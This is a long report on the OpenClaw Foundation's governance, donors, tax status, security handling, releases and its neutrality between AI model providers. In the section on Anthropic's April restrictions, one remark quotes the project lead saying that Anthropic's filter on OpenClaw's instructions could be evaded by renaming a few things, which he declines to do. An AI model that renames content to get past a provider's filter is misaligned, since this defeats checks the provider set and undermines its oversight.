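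Before Python had a council, its creator, Guido van Rossum, led it as "benevolent dictator" for nearly three decades, during which he held jobs at Google and Dropbox. In July 2018, worn out by an argument over a small addition to the language, he gave up the role and declined to name a successor. The other developers spent the rest of the year choosing a new system and elected the first council in early 2019. The delay was manageable because Python changes slowly, but it would be harder for OpenClaw, which receives security reports every day. Koc seems the most likely person to take over if Steinberger left, but the foundation has not said whether the board, the maintainers or Steinberger himself would choose the successor.

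## Who pays, and what the money has bought

The foundation pays the salaries of Koc and his nine colleagues, so their independence from OpenAI depends partly on who funds it. In July, OpenClaw thanked four major donors: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan and OpenAI. It said the university was the largest and that many more donors were in the pipeline, but gave no amounts. Companies also give the project a great deal of non-cash help by lending it engineers, servers and AI models, and OpenAI's share of that help could easily be worth more than its donation.

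### The four named donors

Offline Holdings shares a name with Offline Ventures, Morin's investment firm, and probably belongs to him, although the founders have not explained the connection. If it does, the foundation's chairperson is also one of its main donors and oversees how it spends his money. This is common in young charities, and it gives the foundation some money that doesn't come from an AI company.

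Lobster Computer Company is probably the Lobster Compute Company, a new business mentioned in the University of Michigan's *U-M launches Institute for Agentic Computing* (2026). The university's endowment is a founding investor. Duraisamy helps lead the institute, which the university opened in April as a hub for research on AI agents. Duraisamy (2026) writes in *ClawCon, Peter Steinberger quotes, Why I am excited, New Institute, etc* that the company will invest in businesses built with OpenClaw and put some of its capital into the project and its community. Neither text names the people who run Lobster or its other investors.

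If the two Lobsters are the same company, the university's money may reach the foundation both as a donation and through a business the university partly owns. The university's April article mentions the investment and the institute but no donation, so the gift may have come later. Daniel Feder, who manages investments for the endowment, described Lobster as a way to back businesses that rely on OpenClaw. Like Morin, the university hopes to make money from such companies, which would be harmed if OpenAI closed the software.

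But the university's stake in OpenAI is probably worth far more than anything it has put into OpenClaw, even if it isn't worth the reported $2 billion. The university invested $20 million before ChatGPT existed, and court documents give the stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, according to The Next Web. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* treats this as the stake's estimated worth once OpenAI's shares trade publicly. The figure is exactly 100 times the investment, the same limit OpenAI set in 2019 on its first investors' returns, so it may be a contractual ceiling and not a valuation.

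The endowment has also backed Altman separately. Feder told Fortune (2023) that the university was the only outside investor in a fund run by Altman's venture firm, Hydrazine. OpenAI also provides the university with research funding and computing power under an agreement described in the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*.

There is no sign that OpenAI asked the university to donate, and a large endowment holds stakes in many companies without doing what they want. Still, the founders' case relies on other donors to balance OpenAI, and the largest of them would profit from OpenAI's success. A donor with no stake in OpenAI would balance it better.

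Some coverage of the launch called OpenAI the only confirmed financial supporter and described the university as just a partner. The founders' list contradicts this and is better evidence, because the founders know who gave them money and the university could easily have objected to a false claim. The coverage may have meant that only OpenAI's support had been confirmed elsewhere. If the founders are right that the university gives the most, OpenAI must provide less than half of the donated money, whatever the total.

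### What OpenAI gives besides money

OpenAI pays the salaries of Steinberger and his colleagues at Claw Labs. It also supplies the project with Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws, and free use of its AI models.

In May, Steinberger revealed the scale of this last item by posting a screenshot of his OpenAI account. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, the account had used $1,305,088.81 worth of AI in 30 days. The charge covered 7.6 million requests and 603 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI paid for all of it. In February, Steinberger had said the whole project was losing no more than 20,000 a month.

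The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI* reports that a team of about three people at OpenAI used the tokens to keep roughly 100 copies of Codex running. Some agents reviewed pull requests, looked for security holes in new commits, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Others watched for drops in performance and reported them on Discord. A few listened to the team's meetings and started writing features that people mentioned.

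The price of a month's help could be anywhere from $12,000 to $1.3 million. The higher figure reflects Steinberger's use of a fast mode, and he said the normal speed would have cost about $300,000. Tom's Hardware calculates that roughly 60 Codex subscriptions at $200 a month, or $12,000 in total, would have covered the same amount of work. OpenAI sells those subscriptions at a steep discount to attract programmers. What it cost OpenAI to run the models is not public.

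OpenAI also gets something for its money. Steinberger called the spending research into how people would build software if tokens cost nothing, which is useful to a company that sells a coding agent. Asked about the return, he said that everything his team builds is open source and works with other leading models. The spending can benefit both OpenAI and people outside it, and OpenAI has more reason to keep paying if it is learning something.

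### Staff, servers and testing from other companies

OpenAI is one of many companies that contribute in kind. The July announcement lists most of these contributions, and Steinberger mentioned Nvidia's in his April talk.

| Supporter | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers, and a direct line to its own security team for sharing information about flaws |
| Microsoft | Improvements to the code, and work on a companion app for Windows |
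| Red Hat | A dedicated team that includes a core maintainer |
| Nvidia | Engineers who help to check security reports |
| Atlassian | Work on business deployment, audit records and the handling of passwords |
| Blacksmith | Machines that run automated tests |
| Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub | Hosting and other infrastructure |

Red Hat announced its support on September 9 in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, a post by Watt (2026), one of its vice presidents. In what appears to be an earlier version, Red Hat calls itself a "founding member", but "sponsor" fits better because the foundation has not announced any form of membership. In that earlier version, Red Hat promises engineers, led by the maintainer Sally O'Malley, but does not mention a sum of money.

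It also gives an unusually frank reason for the sponsorship. When a project becomes popular, people worry that "a single corporate backer" might change its license or move free features into a paid version. Red Hat wants to prevent this because it sells businesses a platform for running OpenClaw and other agents. This commercial interest is a more dependable motive than goodwill, and Microsoft and Nvidia have a similar one because of their own products.

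If one of the hosting companies left, the foundation could probably find another. Losing Tencent's maintainers would hurt more, but several other companies employ people who know the code. OpenAI's contribution would be the hardest to replace, because it includes Steinberger's time and the models his team uses for its work.

### How US tax law tests for public support

The US tax code divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company and faces stricter rules, including a ban on most business dealings with its large donors. A new organization counts as a private foundation unless it shows that it is a public charity. The founders have not said which kind theirs is, but they presumably want it to be a public charity.

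An organization usually qualifies by showing that at least a third of its support comes from the public. The calculation covers five years and includes gifts, grants and investment income. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, so one rich donor can't make up the third alone. Gifts from government bodies and from most charities with broad public support count in full.

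Suppose the foundation receives $10 million over five years. OpenAI gives $6 million, a public university gives $3 million, and ten small donors give $100,000 each. The 2% limit is then $200,000, which affects OpenAI but not the small donors. The university's money counts in full because the university belongs to a state. If a company had given the $3 million instead, the limit would apply to that gift too.

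| Donor | Amount given | Counted, if the second donor is a public university | Counted, if the second donor is a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Second donor | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten small donors | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $4,200,000 (42%) | $1,400,000 (14%) |

The foundation passes the test easily with the university, although OpenAI funds 60% of its work. With the company, it falls well short of the one-third mark, even though OpenAI's gift and any influence that comes with it are the same. The test measures how widely a charity raises its money and was not designed to show whether losing one donor could force it to close.

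The example assumes that OpenAI is the largest donor, though the founders say it is not. It still shows how useful the University of Michigan is to the foundation, since one large gift from a public university could almost satisfy the test by itself. The IRS would count that money as OpenAI's only if OpenAI had given it to the university specifically to pass on to the foundation, and nothing suggests that it did.

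A charity that gets less than a third of its support from the public can still qualify if it gets at least 10% and shows that it is set up to attract public support. The foundation with two corporate donors, at 14%, might pass this way. The IRS also considers whether the board represents the public or mainly a few donors, which bears more directly on independence. A board whose only named member probably owns one of the four main donors would be weak evidence of public representation.

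The IRS treats a new organization as a public charity for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test, so the foundation probably won't need to meet the test until 2031. Free services, such as the use of OpenAI's models, generally don't count as support, so OpenAI could be covering much of the project's cost without affecting the percentage.

### What the first tax return will show

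The foundation's annual return, Form 990, will be the first public account of its finances. If its tax year ends in December, the return for 2026 is due in mid-May 2027, or mid-November with an automatic extension. Once it has filed, the foundation must give a copy to anyone who asks.

The tax return will show the foundation's total donations and its spending on salaries, but it may not show how much OpenAI gave. A public charity reports its large donors to the IRS but can remove their names from the public copy, so readers might learn that somebody gave $2 million without learning who. A private foundation has to publish the names. The founders could publish each major donor's share before then, which would help their case if the university does give the most.

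### Who handled the security reports

The ten salaried employees are the clearest result of the donations. Before July, Osawa and Drew reported, volunteers were trying to keep up with the technical and logistical work. It is harder to tell how much the software has improved since the foundation began paying people, because the best security figures are from before then.

In his April talk, Steinberger said the project had published about 469 of the 1,142 reports of security flaws and closed 60% of the total. That left roughly 450 open. He thanked engineers from other companies, particularly Nvidia, for helping the volunteers. The foundation was still waiting for its bank at the time, so its donors' money did not fund this work.

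According to the talk, each report took so long partly because a maintainer first has to find out whether an attacker could use the flaw against a real user. One report had the highest possible severity score but concerned a type of limited device access that, according to Steinberger, hardly anyone used. In another case, the attack worked only if the user had exposed the Gateway's access key in a way the project advises against. Fixes took time too, because a rushed one could break the program for everybody.

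Steinberger has an obvious interest in saying that alarming reports are less serious than they look, but security engineers often make the same point about severity scores. It is a good argument for paying people to do this work, because somebody who knows the program well can reject a false alarm in minutes, while a volunteer with a day job may not look at it for a week.

GitHub also helped by accepting the project into its Secure Open Source Fund, which teaches maintainers about security and connects them with others who have the same problems. Josh Lehman said that agents can do nearly anything he asks and that the program taught him what to ask for.

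No comparable count of security reports has appeared for the months since July. If the foundation published one, along with how long the serious reports stayed open, its donors could see whether six paid engineers had made a difference.

### Seven weeks without a release

The record of releases since July is easier to check, and it is mixed. The project had published 106 versions in its first 230 days, about one every two days. That speed caused problems. "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week," a post listed on Steinberger's author page at OpenClaw, covers two troubled releases in late April.

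Releases then stopped for nearly seven weeks, the longest pause in the project's history. Counting 230 days from the repository's creation in November, the pause began on July 12, four days after the founders announced the foundation and the project's first paid staff.

According to OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, the release was delayed because the developers had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and found that doing this properly meant changing nearly everything else. The team was also growing, and its work had outgrown the code and the release process. Version 2.0 came out in August with more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. It contained about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted.

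This suggests that the new staff sped up development but delayed releases for a while. A long pause before a major version is normal for most software, but it is riskier for OpenClaw because users get security fixes by installing new versions. If reports were still arriving at April's rate of almost 17 a day, about 800 came in during the pause. The post does not mention any separate security update in those weeks.

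OpenClaw says it took the extra time to make sure the upgrade would work for existing users, but it did not work for all of them. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* reports that some users upgraded smoothly, while others had broken Gateways, lost automations or failed logins to AI models. Such problems are hard to avoid when half of a program's changes arrive at once, which is a good reason to release smaller updates more often. Nobody has counted how many people had trouble, and users whose upgrade went well have less reason to write about it.

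The size of the release also shows how much the project relies on AI for its own development. The project accepted 16,000 changes in seven weeks, or more than 300 a day, far too many for ten employees and a few dozen volunteers to read closely. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Steinberger said the team now builds OpenClaw through a shared OpenClaw agent, and he credited "infinite compute" for part of the improvement.

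If OpenAI stopped paying for that compute, and the work still needed as many tokens as Steinberger's team used in May, the bill would be about $3.6 million a year at normal speed and list prices. By comparison, ten employees who each cost $250,000 a year would come to $2.5 million. The foundation could cut the bill by running fewer agents or using cheaper models, and another AI company might supply its own models for free. But until the foundation made such an arrangement, it would have to accept far fewer changes.

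## Whether OpenClaw stays neutral between AI companies

OpenAI pays for the agents that help build OpenClaw, but anyone can run the program on a competitor's models. The project's neutrality depends on which models the software can run, which ones it recommends, and what they cost the user. OpenClaw's maintainers decide which models to support and recommend, while the AI companies set the prices. For part of the spring of 2026, many of Anthropic's subscribers had to pay far more than OpenAI's to use OpenClaw in the same way.

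### Models the software can run

OpenClaw supports Anthropic's models thoroughly, even though Anthropic would be the obvious target if Steinberger wanted to hold back one of his employer's competitors. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a documentation page from November, users with an API key (an access key billed by the token) see new Claude models once Anthropic lists them, without updating OpenClaw. The maintainers have also dealt with small peculiarities of these models, such as what happens to a model's saved reasoning when the user switches between Claude models mid-conversation.

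OpenAI's models get similar attention. A contributor added GPT-5.4 to OpenClaw on March 5, for people with an API key and for subscribers.

OpenClaw has added other model providers since Steinberger changed jobs. It seems to have added DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), to the list in *Model Providers* in March. By May, OpenClaw also listed the American developer Arcee, the chip company Cerebras and ByteDance's cloud service. These lists don't show how quickly OpenClaw supported each new model from Google or the open-weight developers. Measuring that would require comparing every major model's launch date with the date OpenClaw had working support for it, and no such comparison has surfaced.

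Several companies with their own models have built products on OpenClaw. OpenClaw said in its July announcement that engineering companies such as Siemens and Cadence use Nvidia's NemoClaw to build agents that check chip designs and run simulations. Nvidia's *Install a local-first AI agent* has the reader skip choosing a model company during set-up and connect OpenClaw to a model on a private server.

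At its Build conference, Microsoft announced Scout, which gives businesses always-on agents with their own identities and company security controls. Tencent has ClawPro, a business platform adapted to the Chinese market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China, so ClawPro's customers there presumably use other companies' models.

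Microsoft and Nvidia are OpenAI's partners as well as its competitors, so their confidence in OpenClaw is weaker evidence that it is neutral than Tencent's. All three would still be taking a large risk if the software worked properly only with OpenAI's models. But each can choose the models in its own product, so OpenClaw's recommendations to everyone else need not matter to them. The founders say they work with "every major AI lab", though the partners they named in July did not include Anthropic or Google.

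### Models it recommends

OpenClaw's early recommendations favored Anthropic, if anyone. An early set-up guide marked the Anthropic API key option as "recommended". The mid-February copy of OpenClaw's *Model Providers* highlighted Venice, a service that sells access to many models, and added that Claude Opus "remains the strongest" of them. In March, when Steinberger was already at OpenAI, the quick-start example still set Claude Opus 4.6 as the default model. By then, the Venice highlight was gone, and the list of companies, which used to begin with OpenAI, was in alphabetical order.

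The current set-up process doesn't obviously favor any AI company. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview*, the program looks for AI services the user can already access, and tests the one the user chooses by sending it a real request. The default model depends on that choice. New Anthropic users got Claude Opus 5.5 in November, and new OpenAI users got GPT-5.6 Sol in September, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*. OpenClaw's *Model providers* explains that users who later connect a second company with the configuration command keep their old default.

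OpenAI's products have one advantage. When a user picks an OpenAI model, OpenClaw may automatically use Codex to run the agent loop, in which case it also installs the necessary plugin. Claude users can use Claude Code for this, but they have to install it themselves and choose it during set-up.

Licensing could explain this apparent favoritism. Codex is open source, so OpenClaw can include what it needs. Claude Code isn't open source, and Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* sets conditions for any product that comes with it preinstalled, including that nobody modifies it. OpenAI still benefits, because its software handles more of the work for its customers than they may realize.

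### Anthropic ends subscription use in April

Most people can pay for a model by the token, through an API key, or buy a subscription with a fixed monthly price and a usage limit. OpenClaw repeatedly sends the model a long context, which can be expensive by the token, and many users therefore relied on subscriptions.

Users could sign in with a ChatGPT subscription before OpenAI hired Steinberger. An old copy of OpenClaw's *OpenAI* (2026) shows that the project's documentation explained how to do so on January 11, when it was still called Clawdbot. Anthropic was less willing to allow this, as Steinberger's Austrian friend had found out. By late March, Anthropic had restricted enough subscribers that Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) gave those cut off instructions for moving to open-weight models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stood to gain from such moves because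 it also sells access to models.

On April 3, Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team announced on X that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agents. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), customers could still use Claude in these agents, but only with an API key or by paying for "extra usage" on top of their plan. The change took effect the next day. It applied first to OpenClaw, and Anthropic planned to extend it to similar tools within weeks, according to The Next Web (2026).

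Anthropic explained that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). This is plausible, since a person might send a few hundred prompts on a busy day, while an agent can make thousands of requests and continue overnight. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) adds that Anthropic was short of computing power because it was the first choice of programmers, who use agents the most.

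Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, and OpenClaw's side accused Anthropic of locking out open source. He had been working for a competitor for less than two months, which gave him a reason to object loudly but doesn't make him wrong. The accusation of a lockout is a little too strong, since Anthropic kept selling Claude to OpenClaw's users at its normal API prices.

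The ban soon became confusing. Cherny said publicly that people could still run Claude Code from the command line, and OpenClaw can work by starting Claude Code that way. On April 21, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had told OpenClaw the same thing. But Steinberger (username steipete) complained on the programmers' forum Hacker News, apparently around then, that Anthropic was still blocking parts of the instructions that OpenClaw sends to the model. He said that it was easy to get around the filter by renaming a few things, but that he would not do so.

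To reduce the strain, he had also turned off OpenClaw's heartbeat by default for people using Claude this way. The heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to check for tasks, and it uses a lot of tokens. A project leader who wanted to drive users away from Claude would be unlikely to do this.

### OpenAI's invitation in May, and the terms since

On May 2, Altman wrote on X that people could now sign in to OpenClaw with their ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. He did not give a reason in the post. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was willing to lose some money on computing to win subscribers among OpenClaw's three million users.

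The sign-in had been in the documentation for almost four months, so Altman was probably advertising and endorsing it more than creating it. His endorsement mattered because Anthropic had just shown users what could happen to an arrangement that a company merely tolerates. By June, OpenClaw's documentation noted that OpenAI "explicitly supports" this use of a subscription.

OpenClaw isn't the only agent that OpenAI lets people use with a ChatGPT subscription. Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, has an agent that accepts one too, according to Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)*.

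Less than two weeks after Altman's post, Anthropic announced that its subscriptions would cover outside agents again, through a separate monthly credit. The credit would be $20 on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, and $100 on the larger Max 5x plan, according to *Anthropic reverses third-party agent ban, introduces Agent SDK credit tier*. Agents would use up this credit at API prices. But many customers were angry because the credit would also replace the more generous allowance for running Claude Code from scripts. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

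Anthropic then paused the plan in a June 15 notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), and confirmed that outside apps still drew on the normal subscription limits. But Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes signing in to Pi, another open-source agent, with a Claude account three weeks later and seeing a warning that Anthropic would charge by the token.

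The difference is probably in how the agent connects. Anthropic's current terms bar outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through a customer's plan, but they let customers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's usual method fits this rule because it starts the copy of Claude Code on the user's computer and never reads the login. OpenClaw also lets users paste in and save a long-lived subscription token, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's ban on developers storing such tokens. Anthropic says it may enforce these rules without warning.

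The most recent change made Claude cheaper for some OpenClaw users. In October, Anthropic started giving Max subscribers monthly API credits. Its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets them at $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. Pro subscribers get none. OpenAI still let subscribers use their plans in outside tools that month, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting apps to different models. OpenAI's paying customers, except those on the cheap Go plan, were getting the new GPT-6.1 Sol.

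OpenAI and Anthropic subscribers can now both use their plans in OpenClaw, though OpenAI's permission is broader and less likely to be withdrawn suddenly. The Next Web's headline in May, that OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to OpenClaw and "Anthropic banned it", is therefore out of date.

### What one month costs

Suppose that someone's agent makes 100 requests to a model every day, or 3,000 a month. Each request contains 40,000 tokens of instructions and conversation, and the model returns 500. Of the 40,000 tokens, the model has already read 36,000 in the last few minutes, and Anthropic charges much less for these because it keeps them in a cache. With Claude Opus 5.5 and an API key, the month costs:

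| Type of text | Tokens a month | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 108 million | $0.20 | $21.60 |
| New input, which Anthropic adds to the cache | 12 million | $5.00 | $60.00 |
| Output | 1.5 million | $20.00 | $30.00 |
| Total | 121.5 million | | $111.60 |

The smaller Sonnet 5.5 would cost $66.60. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest Claude model in OpenClaw's documentation, would cost $12.75 even without a cache.

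The cache makes a big difference to the cost. It lasts five minutes by default, and if it had expired before every request, the month with Opus would have cost $630. An agent that works in bursts will cost much closer to the lower figure than one that runs every half hour to check the mail.

Last spring, Claude Pro and ChatGPT Plus each cost $20 a month, and Claude Max started at $100. Any of these plans would cover the same month's work if it stayed within the plan's limits, which is far from certain for the $20 plans. A Max 5x subscriber could also use an API key, let October's new credit pay for $100 of the $111.60, and keep the whole subscription for other work.

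Heavy users save much more. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, written by a self-described demanding user with a Max subscription, reported in April that OpenClaw would now cost $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or about 4 to 15 times the price of a Max plan. Ten times the usage in the example would cost $1,116, also in that range. The Next Web reported increases of up to 50 times, which is possible for someone on a $20 plan who had been getting $1,000 worth of Claude.

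OpenAI's API has this problem too. At normal speed, the tokens Steinberger used in May would have cost roughly 50 cents per million, and at that rate the example would come to about $60. His agents may have used the cache more or less than the one in the example, and prices have changed since, but the comparison suggests the two companies' API prices are not very far apart. In April, the large difference in cost was between people who could use a subscription and people who could not.

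### Who tilted the market

The Next Web saw OpenAI's influence in this, writing in May that OpenClaw's users were "being funnelled toward ChatGPT" and that the foundation "gives OpenAI deniability". On this reading, OpenAI hired the lead developer, paid for the project's computing and then opened its subscriptions so that the most popular agent would bring it customers while remaining formally independent.

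OpenAI surely wanted those customers, but the order of events suggests that it didn't get them through its influence over OpenClaw. Before OpenAI hired Steinberger, ChatGPT subscriptions already worked in OpenClaw and Anthropic had blocked at least one subscriber. Anthropic's decision in April changed users' costs the most. OpenAI took advantage of it in May, and could have done so just as easily if Steinberger had gone to Meta.

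That doesn't clear OpenAI completely. Anthropic may have restricted OpenClaw sooner because OpenClaw's creator now worked for a competitor. If so, the hire indirectly affected prices. But Anthropic's stated reason applies to any heavily used agent, and its plan to extend the ban to similar tools supports that explanation. OpenClaw's automatic use of Codex could also keep people with OpenAI after they have forgotten why they chose it.

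Weekly figures on which models OpenClaw's users run would help show whether Anthropic's prices or OpenClaw itself caused any shift away from Claude. If prices were the cause, Claude's share should have fallen sharply after April 4 and recovered at least partly once subscriptions worked again. A steady decline that began before April, or that followed a change to OpenClaw's set-up process, would suggest that the project was steering users. Neither OpenClaw nor the AI companies appear to have published these figures.

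The same figures from Pi and OpenCode, another open-source agent, would be a useful comparison because no OpenAI employee runs either one, and Anthropic restricted subscriptions in both, as it did in OpenClaw. If their users left Claude at about the same rate as OpenClaw's, Anthropic's pricing explains the shift. If OpenClaw's users moved to OpenAI in much larger numbers, something about OpenClaw itself probably caused the move.
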